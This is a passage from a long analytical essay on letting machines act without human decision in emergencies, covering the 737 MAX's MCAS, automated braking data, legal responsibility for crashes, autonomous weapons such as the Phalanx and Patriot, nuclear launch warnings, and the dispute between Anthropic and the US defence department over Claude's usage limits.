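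The opposite mistake is to let a machine act forcefully on poor evidence. Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if it seemed to be pointing too far above the oncoming airflow. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Faulty readings from a single sensor led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

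Each time MCAS acted, it could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. Pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and it had assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator.

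An override that works only in calm conditions is of little use in an emergency caused by the machine. Crews could cut the electric power to the stabiliser, and a different Lion Air crew had saved the same aircraft this way the day before the crash. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but at high speed they couldn't turn the manual wheel to bring the nose back up. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

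The aircraft could fly without MCAS, so doing nothing was nearly always safe, while a false alarm could kill everyone on board. Such a system needs much better evidence before it acts than a car's automatic brake does. If one sensor in 10,000 gives a dangerously wrong reading on a flight, two independent sensors will both do so about once in 100 million flights. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never more strongly than the pilots can counter with the column. The F-16's recovery system, by contrast, was designed from the beginning with avoiding harm as the first priority.

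### Where the advantage is established

The evidence for a machine advantage depends on the kind of emergency and on what the machine replaces:

| Emergency | Measured advantage? | Data that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A driver fails to brake for the vehicle ahead | Yes, large | False stops per million miles |
| A driver fails to brake for a pedestrian in daylight | Yes, but its size is uncertain | More crashes, with records of whether the system was on |
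| A driver fails to brake for a pedestrian on an unlit road | Not reliably | Crash data for cars that pass night-time tests |
| A robotaxi meets a sudden danger | Probably, in company simulations | Independent simulations that also vary the approach speed |
| A car must choose between braking and swerving | No | Records of what happened to everyone nearby |
| A machine acts on one unreliable sensor | No, and it may do great harm | Failure rates and tests of the override |

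For robotaxis, the most useful missing number is the count of emergencies that ended without a crash. Suppose two fleets each have 10 pedestrian crashes in 100 million miles. If one had 1,000 emergencies and the other 50, the first avoided a crash in 99% of them and the second in 80%. The first fleet handles the last seconds better but has emergencies far more often, and neither difference can be seen from the crash rates alone.

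Companies already have most of the records needed for this calculation, because their cars save what the sensors detected. A regulator could require them to report every emergency manoeuvre, with the car's speed, the moment the danger became visible and the moment braking began. It would have to define an emergency the same way for every company, perhaps by the braking needed to avoid a collision, as UN Regulation 157 does. Independent researchers could then model a careful human driver in the same situations, first at the car's speed and then at the speed the model predicts that driver would choose.

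## Who answers for a decision nobody had time to make

Records of emergency manoeuvres could show whether a car braked as soon as a careful person would have, but not who should answer for the harm when the car hits somebody anyway. Courts already face this question with human drivers, who also have to act before they can think in emergencies.

### Drivers in a sudden emergency

In November 1990 Elmo Knutson was driving in Phoenix, Arizona, when a car came out of a shopping centre and headed towards him in his lane. He accelerated, swerved left across a double yellow line and hit a pickup truck, seriously injuring its driver, Bruce Myhaver. A jury found Knutson not liable. He had moved the danger from himself to someone who had been safe, which critics of programmed swerves would forbid a car to do.

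The judge had told the jurors about the "sudden emergency" doctrine. Under it, people who meet an unexpected danger through no negligence of their own and react reasonably aren't negligent, even if hindsight shows they could have done better. The Supreme Court of Arizona upheld the verdict in *Myhaver v. Knutson* (Feldman, 1997). It explained that drivers must still act as a reasonable person would, but a reasonable person with no time can't predict the effects of each choice. A Florida court, quoted in *The Sudden Emergency Doctrine in Florida*, described such a reaction as "purposeful action" but "not on the plane of conscious deliberation".

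The doctrine doesn't protect drivers who helped cause the emergency, for example by speeding. Feldman also confines it to events that a driver couldn't be expected to anticipate. In an earlier case about a truck that hit a 16-year-old skateboarder at night, the same court ruled that jurors should not have been told that drivers needn't anticipate children suddenly appearing. A human driver who hit a child outside a school at drop-off time, as the Waymo taxi did in Santa Monica, might therefore get little help from the doctrine.

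Some courts no longer instruct juries on the sudden emergency doctrine. The Supreme Court of Arkansas abolished the instruction as inherently confusing in *Wiles v. Webb* (1997). North Carolina keeps it, and under its model jury instructions, N.C.P.I.'s *Negligence Issue* (2022), people in a sudden emergency needn't show the judgement expected of people with more time. The difference is smaller than it looks, because jurors who never hear of the doctrine can still consider the lack of time when they decide what was reasonable.

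German criminal law also distinguishes justification, which makes an act lawful, from excuse, which leaves the act unlawful but spares the person blame. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies harming one interest to save a substantially greater one, but German lawyers generally don't treat several lives as a greater interest than one. Section 35 excuses people who act unlawfully to save themselves, a relative or someone else close to them. Lawyers disagree about whether killing one stranger to save several others can also be excused. This is why the German Ethics Commission wrote that a driver who does so acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably.

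The distinction between an excuse and a justification matters for machines because excuses depend on fear, pressure and lack of time. A car feels no fear, and the engineers who program it have months to think. So an excuse for a startled driver doesn't cover a programmed swerve, which needs a justification. If German law has no justification for killing one person to save several, a carmaker can't lawfully program a swerve that a terrified driver might make without being punished.

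### A swerve planned at a desk

The philosopher Patrick Lin made this asymmetry well known. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), he imagines a driver who is startled by a small animal, steers into oncoming traffic and kills a family. Prosecutors would probably not charge the driver, because he acted in a split second and without malice. A programmer who makes a car do the same thing is under no such time pressure. Lin says the programmer's decision "looks more like premeditated homicide", in a passage quoted in Slaw's *Can a Self-Driving, Autonomous Car Really React in an Accident?*

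Lin still expects programmers to choose how the car responds. A car that always braked hard would sometimes make things worse, since hard braking can be wrong on a wet road or with a lorry close behind. Programmers have time to decide, so they have to make better decisions than a startled driver.

Unlike reflexes, planned decisions also form a pattern that people can predict. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to minimise harm would steer towards the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. A fleet of such cars would penalise people for protecting themselves, and Lin fears that some riders would stop wearing helmets. A panicking driver might hit the same rider, but other riders couldn't predict that, so they wouldn't change their habits.

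In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, Nyholm and Smids (2016) contrast deciding during an emergency with planning for one. A human driver who has to choose between hitting one person and hitting five is in much the same position as someone in a trolley problem. The people who program a car are instead making a contingency plan. Citizens, lawyers, engineers and manufacturers can all take part, and they can consider anything they think relevant. If they leave the car without a planned response, they knowingly give up a responsibility they could have met.

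Nyholm and Smids add that planners and drivers may need different standards. Minimising expected deaths may be a sensible aim for software, even if it would be a harsh standard for a driver who had one second to react. People who planned a swerve can't plead lack of time, as the driver can, but they may have a better reason for it than the driver had.

### Airbags and vaccines

"Premeditated homicide" usually describes a plan to kill somebody. Engineers who write a rule for swerving don't know whom it will harm, or whether it will harm anyone. In an example from Nyholm and Smids, a heavy truck veers towards a car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly person is walking. Even as the crash begins, the car can't determine for certain the truck's weight, how slippery the road is or whether the truck's driver will steer back. The pedestrian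 might also step aside. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people who would reject a swerve certain to kill the pedestrian might accept one with a 1% chance of doing so to save the five.

The Ethics Commission's comparison with vaccination rests on the same uncertainty. For manufacturers, the Commission adds a comparison with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to reduce the risk. This defence depends on the manufacturer having had time and used it well, whereas a driver's excuse is that there was no time to think.

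The history of airbags supports this comparison only in part. The US road safety agency estimates that front airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives. They also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, most of them children. Nearly all of these deaths involved older cars, because manufacturers began fitting less forceful airbags in the late 1990s. Few people would call the engineers murderers. But the Commission's vaccination argument applies only if everyone's risk falls equally, and early airbags put children in the front seat in greater danger.

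A programmed swerve also differs from an airbag in whom it harms. An airbag that kills has usually harmed someone it was meant to protect, while a car that swerves into a pedestrian to save its passengers harms a stranger while working as designed. The airbag comparison therefore suits a car that brakes for a shadow or fails to detect a cyclist better than one that steers towards somebody. Calling the swerve "premeditated homicide" is an exaggeration if the rule imposes a small risk on people nobody can identify, but it is closer to the truth if the rule makes the car steer at someone it is almost certain to kill.

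### The responsibility gap

Lin worries that designers are too responsible for what the car does, while other philosophers worry that nobody is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. This condition is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. People who use the machine as its manual describes are responsible for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual says.

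Machines that learn during use upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so they miss a business meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and the building's owner did nothing wrong. Such machines learn by trial and error, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Society can either do without the machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover everything they do.

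Matthias also mentions machines that are too fast for a person to control in real time, such as the computer that runs a nuclear power plant. But speed alone doesn't create the same gap. Engineers can predict what a fast brake with fixed rules will do, but they can't predict what a learned system will do, even a slow one.

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong target, and once the aircraft learns from experience, they control its choices no more than parents control their grown-up children. The officer who sent it out would be punished for a choice the machine made. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such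 a weapon is wrong, because a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Road traffic has never met that standard, and a jury may decide that a driver who injured someone was not negligent. Sparrow accepts that accidents also happen in war, but objects to a method of fighting that *typically* leaves nobody responsible. For self-driving cars, then, the argument depends on how often the people who built and released them could not have foreseen what the cars did.

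Among the critics, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that either the harm is nobody's fault or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Kiener (2025) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that there is too much responsibility, not too little. Peter Königs, according to Champagne, accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is a problem.

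The first reply works well for cars. A company that releases a learned system after poor testing is to blame for releasing it, even if no engineer foresaw the particular crash. If the testing was thorough and the risk low, there may be nobody to blame for a death. The difficulty remains, because somebody still has to decide how much testing is enough and how low the risk must be.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Because the person volunteers, this partly addresses Sparrow's complaint about fairness. It guarantees that someone will answer for any harm, but it doesn't make that person guilty of it. An executive who signed such a promise and did everything possible to make the company's driverless cars safe would have done nothing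 wrong if one of them killed someone.

### Whether an exception widens the gap

An emergency exception mostly reveals an existing gap in responsibility. Without the exception, the car's default behavior would determine what happened. If a human were driving, a reflex would determine it, and a court might well find that the driver wasn't negligent.

When the car follows a fixed rule, the exception can even narrow the gap, because somebody chose the response and can explain it. Knutson could have said little to explain the swerve except that there was no time. The premeditation objection and the gap objection can't both apply in full to the same response, because if engineers planned it closely enough for the charge of premeditation to make sense, they could also predict it.

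The gap in responsibility widens if the car's response is learned and nobody tested it in similar situations. It also widens if a company uses the exception when there was time to ask a person, as there was before the Cruise taxi in San Francisco started moving again.

### Blame for the nearest human

Keeping a person nominally in charge can give everyone else someone to blame, even if it seems to settle who is responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nominal supervisor takes the blame despite having little real control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers.

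People seem inclined to blame someone for harm even when that person had no direct control over it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which participants held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible for harm, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee possible harm.

The criminal case over the Uber crash in Tempe is the best-known test of Elish's point. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which could have meant years in prison. Prosecutors said Vasquez had been watching a television programme on a phone. The defence said the programme was only playing in the background while Vasquez checked work messages. Vasquez first pleaded not guilty,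 but in July 2023 pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

Elish's description fits only part of this case. The federal investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to act, so Vasquez wasn't blamed purely for something no human could control. Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly putting someone at substantial risk. The conviction is easiest to defend as a judgement on the time Vasquez spent looking away rather than on the last second.

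Uber also had time, far more than the operator did. It had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and relied on that one to stay alert for hours with almost nothing to do. The investigators listed its poor safety procedures and poor supervision of operators as contributing causes. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes a university course that discussed a crash of this kind, suggests that the people who set up the system had expected the driver to be "superhuman". It also treats the driver's ability to bring a device that plays videos into the car as a design fault. If both the operator and the company made dangerous choices well before the emergency, it is hard to see why only the operator should have a criminal record.

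### German and British law

Rule 10 of the Ethics Commission's report shifts accountability from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of automated systems, and to the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Germany and Britain have both moved in this direction, but they treat the person in the driving seat differently.

| | Germany | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the driving seat while the car drives itself | Is still legally the driver; may look away but must stay ready to take over | Is a "user-in-charge", whom nobody can prosecute for the way the car drives |
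| Who pays the victim first | The car's keeper, through insurance, even if nobody was at fault | The car's insurer, which can then claim from whoever was responsible |
| Who answers for a badly designed system | The manufacturer, mainly under product liability law | The company that obtained the car's authorisation, which can be fined or lose it |
| A car with no driver | A technical supervisor answers for their own mistakes | A licensed operator has to oversee the journey |

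Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving left in place the existing liability of a car's keeper, who is usually its owner. The keeper pays up to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, twice the limit for ordinary cars. This protects victims well because they needn't prove that anyone made a mistake. But it only partly follows rule 10, because the manufacturer pays only if someone shows that the car was defective. A revised EU directive should make defects easier to prove. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

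The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the nominal driver more firmly. It gives the "user-in-charge" immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but not for matters such as being uninsured. The immunity ends if the car issues a transition demand and the person doesn't take over within the time allowed. The car must therefore give the person enough time to prepare, and it must deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. A law like this might not have helped Vasquez in the Uber crash, because the immunity applies only to cars that regulators have approved to drive without supervision, and Uber's was still a test vehicle.

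The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold information, and the company must nominate an individual responsible for what it provides. This is a narrow version of Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, because the named person answers for honesty about the risks, over which they have some control, and not for every manoeuvre the vehicle makes.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it cannot work without further regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026. In early 2026 it was still gathering evidence on the detailed rules. The immunity will not apply to anyone until regulators begin to authorise cars under the Act.

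### What liability leaves undone

Clear liability can provide accountability in place of a human decision in the last two seconds before a crash. A driver's reflex never provided much accountability. A company that chose how the car would respond, tested that response and can change it is a better party to hold to account than a startled driver or a supervisor with a second's notice.

Liability does less to prevent machine error. It gives companies a reason to correct a mistake only if the correction costs less than the compensation they expect to pay. Suppose a better sensor would cost €20 million a year and prevent five deaths a year, each of which would cost the company €1 million in compensation. A company that considered only its liability would leave the sensor out and save €15 million a year. Regulators therefore need the power to require the sensor or take the cars off the road, even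 if the company pays its victims promptly.

The other two reasons for requiring a human decision were judgement of the particular case and respect for human dignity, and compensation provides neither. This is a weak argument for keeping the requirement in an imminent crash, but a strong one when there is time to decide. For example, a hospital that let software withdraw treatment from patients couldn't make up for the lack of a human decision by promising to pay damages for every error.

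An explanation after a death can still meet part of what dignity requires. Sparrow writes that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. An insurer can pay them without giving them this information. The family of someone killed by a panicking driver may learn only that the driver panicked, but the makers of an automated car could explain why they chose its speed, braking threshold and response. They can explain this only if they made those choices beforehand and kept the records, and the family will hear the explanation only if the law makes the company disclose the records.

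## Whether the exception spreads to weapons and other fields

Engineers can defend a car that brakes for a child without human approval by saying that nobody had time to decide. Military planners can make the same argument for weapons. A missile may reach a ship within a minute of appearing on its radar, and the crew may die if they have to wait for an admiral's permission. Critics of emergency exceptions therefore worry that a principle people accept for automatic braking will be extended to decisions to kill.

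In war, unlike on the road, an opponent can create the emergency on purpose. Attackers choose fast missiles, or fire many at once, to leave the defender no time to think. If a shortage of time is enough to justify an exception, any rival can trigger it. Two rivals can keep doing this to each other, because each side's faster weapons give the other a reason to hand more decisions to machines. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that some senior American defence leaders already argue that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

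### Ships and bases with automatic defences

Ships have little time to respond to a low-flying missile because the curve of the Earth hides it from their radar until it is close. A radar mounted 20 metres up can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water only once it is within about 28 km. At 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship in about 92 seconds. A supersonic missile flying at 850 metres per second takes 33 seconds. In that time, the crew has to notice the missile, decide what it is and fire early enough for an interceptor to meet it at a safe distance.

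Many warships therefore carry a last line of defence that can fire by itself. The best-known is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since about 1980. When the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for fast objects heading for the ship, uses their speed and course to determine whether they are threats, and shoots at them until they are gone. It can hit a missile only in roughly the last 2 km of its approach, which a missile at 300 metres per second covers in under 7 seconds. A land version protects bases from rockets and mortar shells.

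The crew still decides when to turn on the automatic mode and can turn it off, which combines an advance decision with supervision. The argument from the default is strong here because an incoming missile has nobody inside it and doing nothing may kill many people on the ship. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby.

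During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun mistakenly shot down an American aircraft towing the practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

### What Directive 3000.09 exempts

The U.S. Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, but they must have a human supervisor, select only "materiel targets", and serve local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends so many weapons at once that the defenders can't deal with each one.

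The exemption removes only one layer of approval. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and clear procedures for switching them off. They must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator before continuing. By contrast, the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was not required to ask a person once the emergency was over.

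The exemption has grown, though. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) confined it to defending installations and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version adds networked defence, in which the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects, and the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations. Networked defence still protects people, but defending these vehicles and vessels may protect only equipment, which is a much weaker reason to let a machine fire without a human decision.

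It isn't clear how much the special review has restrained anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon was both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the new directive still allows some waivers. The directive also lapses within ten years, by January 2033, unless the department renews it.

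The directive was still the governing policy in mid-2026, when a Senate committee proposed making the directive's review a legal requirement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft would also require human supervision, a way to intervene, manual control if something fails, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. A central repository would collect failures and near misses. The same draft urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

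Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed two months earlier.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two coalition aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

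A British board of inquiry found several causes for the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot's software used broad criteria for recognising missiles that home in on radars, and the descending aircraft met those criteria. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly wasn't working, probably because its power had failed. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew lacked a wider view of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the aircraft's changing course would probably have shown that it wasn't a missile.

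Humans approved the shot that killed Main and Williams, which would satisfy a rule requiring approval before each action. But the crew had little to judge by except the machine's output. Their approval was close to the reflexive kind that, according to the US delegation quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, involves little judgement.

The second shooting involved even less of a decision. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without realising that the battery was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself.

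In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation and called for more operator control. It also noted that real targets were rare. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, and roughly 69% of its alarms would have been real. If it had mistaken one in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms, and only 18% of its alarms would have been real. A system can therefore be right about 99.9% of friendly sorties and still be wrong in most of its alarms. These figures aren't estimates of the Patriot's actual error rate, because many sorties never came near one.

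Giving the decision back to a hurried crew isn't a reliable remedy either. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people aboard. They believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, uses a mistake of that kind to argue for human judgement. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, recalls a long firefight in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised the attack, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but would not let it make the decision. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or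 planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks telling these apart takes judgement that more data can't supply.

The mistake in the story was a human one, so the story is better evidence that someone should answer for the decision, as Ramos immediately did, than that a person would decide well. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little to confuse them, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean. The Patriot shootings are a reason to doubt even this, because both victims were in the sky, and missiles are hard to identify among many friendly aircraft.

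### Nuclear launch and the false alarm of 1983

If lack of time were all that mattered, nuclear launch would be a strong candidate for an exception. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half that. After officers check the warning and give their briefing, the president may have under ten minutes to decide whether to fire back.

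Two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, made this argument in a 2019 article. They wrote that faster and stealthier weapons were leaving the president too little time, and that the United States should consider an automated response based on AI. They were concerned about deterrence, because an enemy who believed that a surprise attack would stop the president from responding might be tempted to try one.

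Governments have so far resisted extending the exception to nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement isn't a treaty, has no means of verification and doesn't bind Russia. Still, two rivals rejected an exception in the field where people most often cite time pressure. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that, unlike a separate bill, the draft would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets.

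The best-known reason for caution is a false alarm on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that ground radar had found nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

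It is too strong to say that Petrov alone prevented a war, because he couldn't have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But a machine that launched missiles in response to every satellite warning of an attack would have started a war.

The rule for deciding when a machine should act gives a different answer for nuclear weapons than for brakes. Braking for a child prevents most of the harm, but launching nuclear weapons doesn't stop the warheads already on their way. At best it may destroy some weapons the enemy hasn't fired yet. Suppose that suffering an attack means a loss of 100, that launching at once reduces this to 95, and that launching on a false alarm means a loss of 100 because it starts a war. If p is the chance that the attack is real, launching is better only when 5p > 100(1 − p), so p must exceed about 95%.

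No plausible warning system would be right in 95% of its alarms. Suppose real attacks occur once in 1,000 years and false alarms once in ten. Only about 1% of alarms would then be real. To reach 95%, the system would have to go about 20,000 years between false alarms, which nobody can test. Sensors that fail independently would help, but all the numbers would still be guesses about events that have never happened.

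A few minutes may be enough time to doubt a warning, though not to decide wisely about a war. Petrov doubted the warning he received because he knew something about how wars start that the satellites' software did not take into account. Waiting is also less dangerous if some weapons can survive an attack. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so a country that has them can still retaliate after the first explosions. Building a force that doesn't have to fire quickly is another example of the preventive approach, because it removes most of the pressure to decide within minutes.

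The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to allow nuclear retaliation even if its entire leadership had been killed. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered making retaliation fully automatic but left the final step to a few officers in a deep bunker.

### Anthropic and the missile-attack question

An argument about missile defence also came up in a dispute over much broader uses of AI. In autumn 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use the company's AI model Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background.

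A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. The official described the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer to work it out if the military called. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence.

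Michael said in a sworn declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call "in real time" for an exception to one of the company's limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the declaration but found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Amodei said again in February 2026 that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. The two sides evidently discussed exceptions, but they give conflicting, unconfirmed accounts of how the missile reply was worded.

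The department's case doesn't depend on that reply. Michael, quoted by Fortune (2026), feared that the software might refuse a request in the middle of an operation and put troops at risk. According to The Republic, he traced the dispute to the planned Golden Dome missile defence programme and wanted a partner that would help with autonomous weapons, because rivals such as China could build them too. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Government officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters.

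Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. According to the court's summary, it objected that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. The limit was purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or switch it off remotely, so it had no technical way to enforce a veto during an attack.

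Requiring soldiers to telephone a company while a missile is in flight would be a bad rule, for the same reason that Uber's reliance on a human operator in Tempe was bad. Anyone who wants Claude to help with missile defence should permit it beforehand. But that permission would not cover drones that choose people to attack on their own. The missile example supports one exception, but the department asked for a general permission. The department's best reply is that nobody can list every emergency in advance, so any list leaves some case in which soldiers would have to call. Every rule with limited exceptions has this problem, which has to be weighed against the harm the limits prevent.

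The courts ruled on how the government may treat a supplier, which did not settle when a weapon may fire without a human decision. After Anthropic refused the department's terms, Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive military contracts. In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court upheld a designation under a separate law. It found that Hegseth had stayed within the limits of that law and the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. One judge dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

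### Acting first and reviewing later

Other fields also let people act in an emergency without the usual permission, provided someone reviews the decision afterwards. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places. Countries may allow it for a few purposes, including finding a kidnapped person and preventing an imminent threat to life. A judge or an independent authority must normally authorise each use. When urgency justifies it, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

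This exception only postpones one person's approval. A police officer still decides to start the search, and no decision with an adverse legal effect on someone may be based on the system's output alone. The 24-hour limit is also easy to check. Deleting the data is an imperfect remedy because it doesn't undo an arrest or make officers forget what they have seen, but it undoes more than any review of a fatal shot could.

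Medicine has a similar exception to the rule that patients must consent to treatment. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient who needs urgent care, but only as far as the emergency requires, and they should explain the treatment once the patient recovers. A patient's known refusal still applies in an emergency. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a doctor had given blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing transfusions. An Ontario court upheld damages of 20,000 Canadian dollars against him, even though the treatment may have saved her life.

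An implanted defibrillator is more like an emergency brake. It monitors the patient's heartbeat and delivers a shock if it detects a dangerous rhythm, often when the patient has fainted and no doctor is present. It also records what it detected, so a doctor can check whether the shock was necessary and change the settings.

That kind of review can improve the exception itself. In a trial of 1,500 patients that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, some devices waited for a much faster heartbeat before treating it. With those settings, the risk of a first unnecessary treatment was 79% lower than with conventional ones, and the risk of death was 55% lower. Doctors had apparently been letting the devices act too readily. Researchers could learn this because the devices kept records and they could compare settings. Armed forces can keep records too, but they often keep the results secret,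 and they can't run trials of missile attacks.

### How a narrow exception could grow

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh asks when accepting one decision makes a later, worse one more likely. He argues that each such slope needs a mechanism, and he treats slippery slopes as neither inevitable nor a fallacy. Several of the mechanisms he describes apply to machines that act in emergencies.

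One exception can make the next cheaper. Once a city has installed cameras to catch robbers, it can use them to follow everyone else at little extra cost. Similarly, a car that can brake and steer by itself needs only new software to swerve towards somebody. Attitudes can also change, because people tend to take what the law allows as evidence of what is right. And people may accept a series of small changes when they would have rejected a single large one.

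UN Regulation 157 seems to be an example of expansion in small steps. It originally limited automated driving to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, at which a car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy. The same amendments allowed automated lane changes. Anyone who accepted the first version only because the cars were slow had reason to feel misled within two years.

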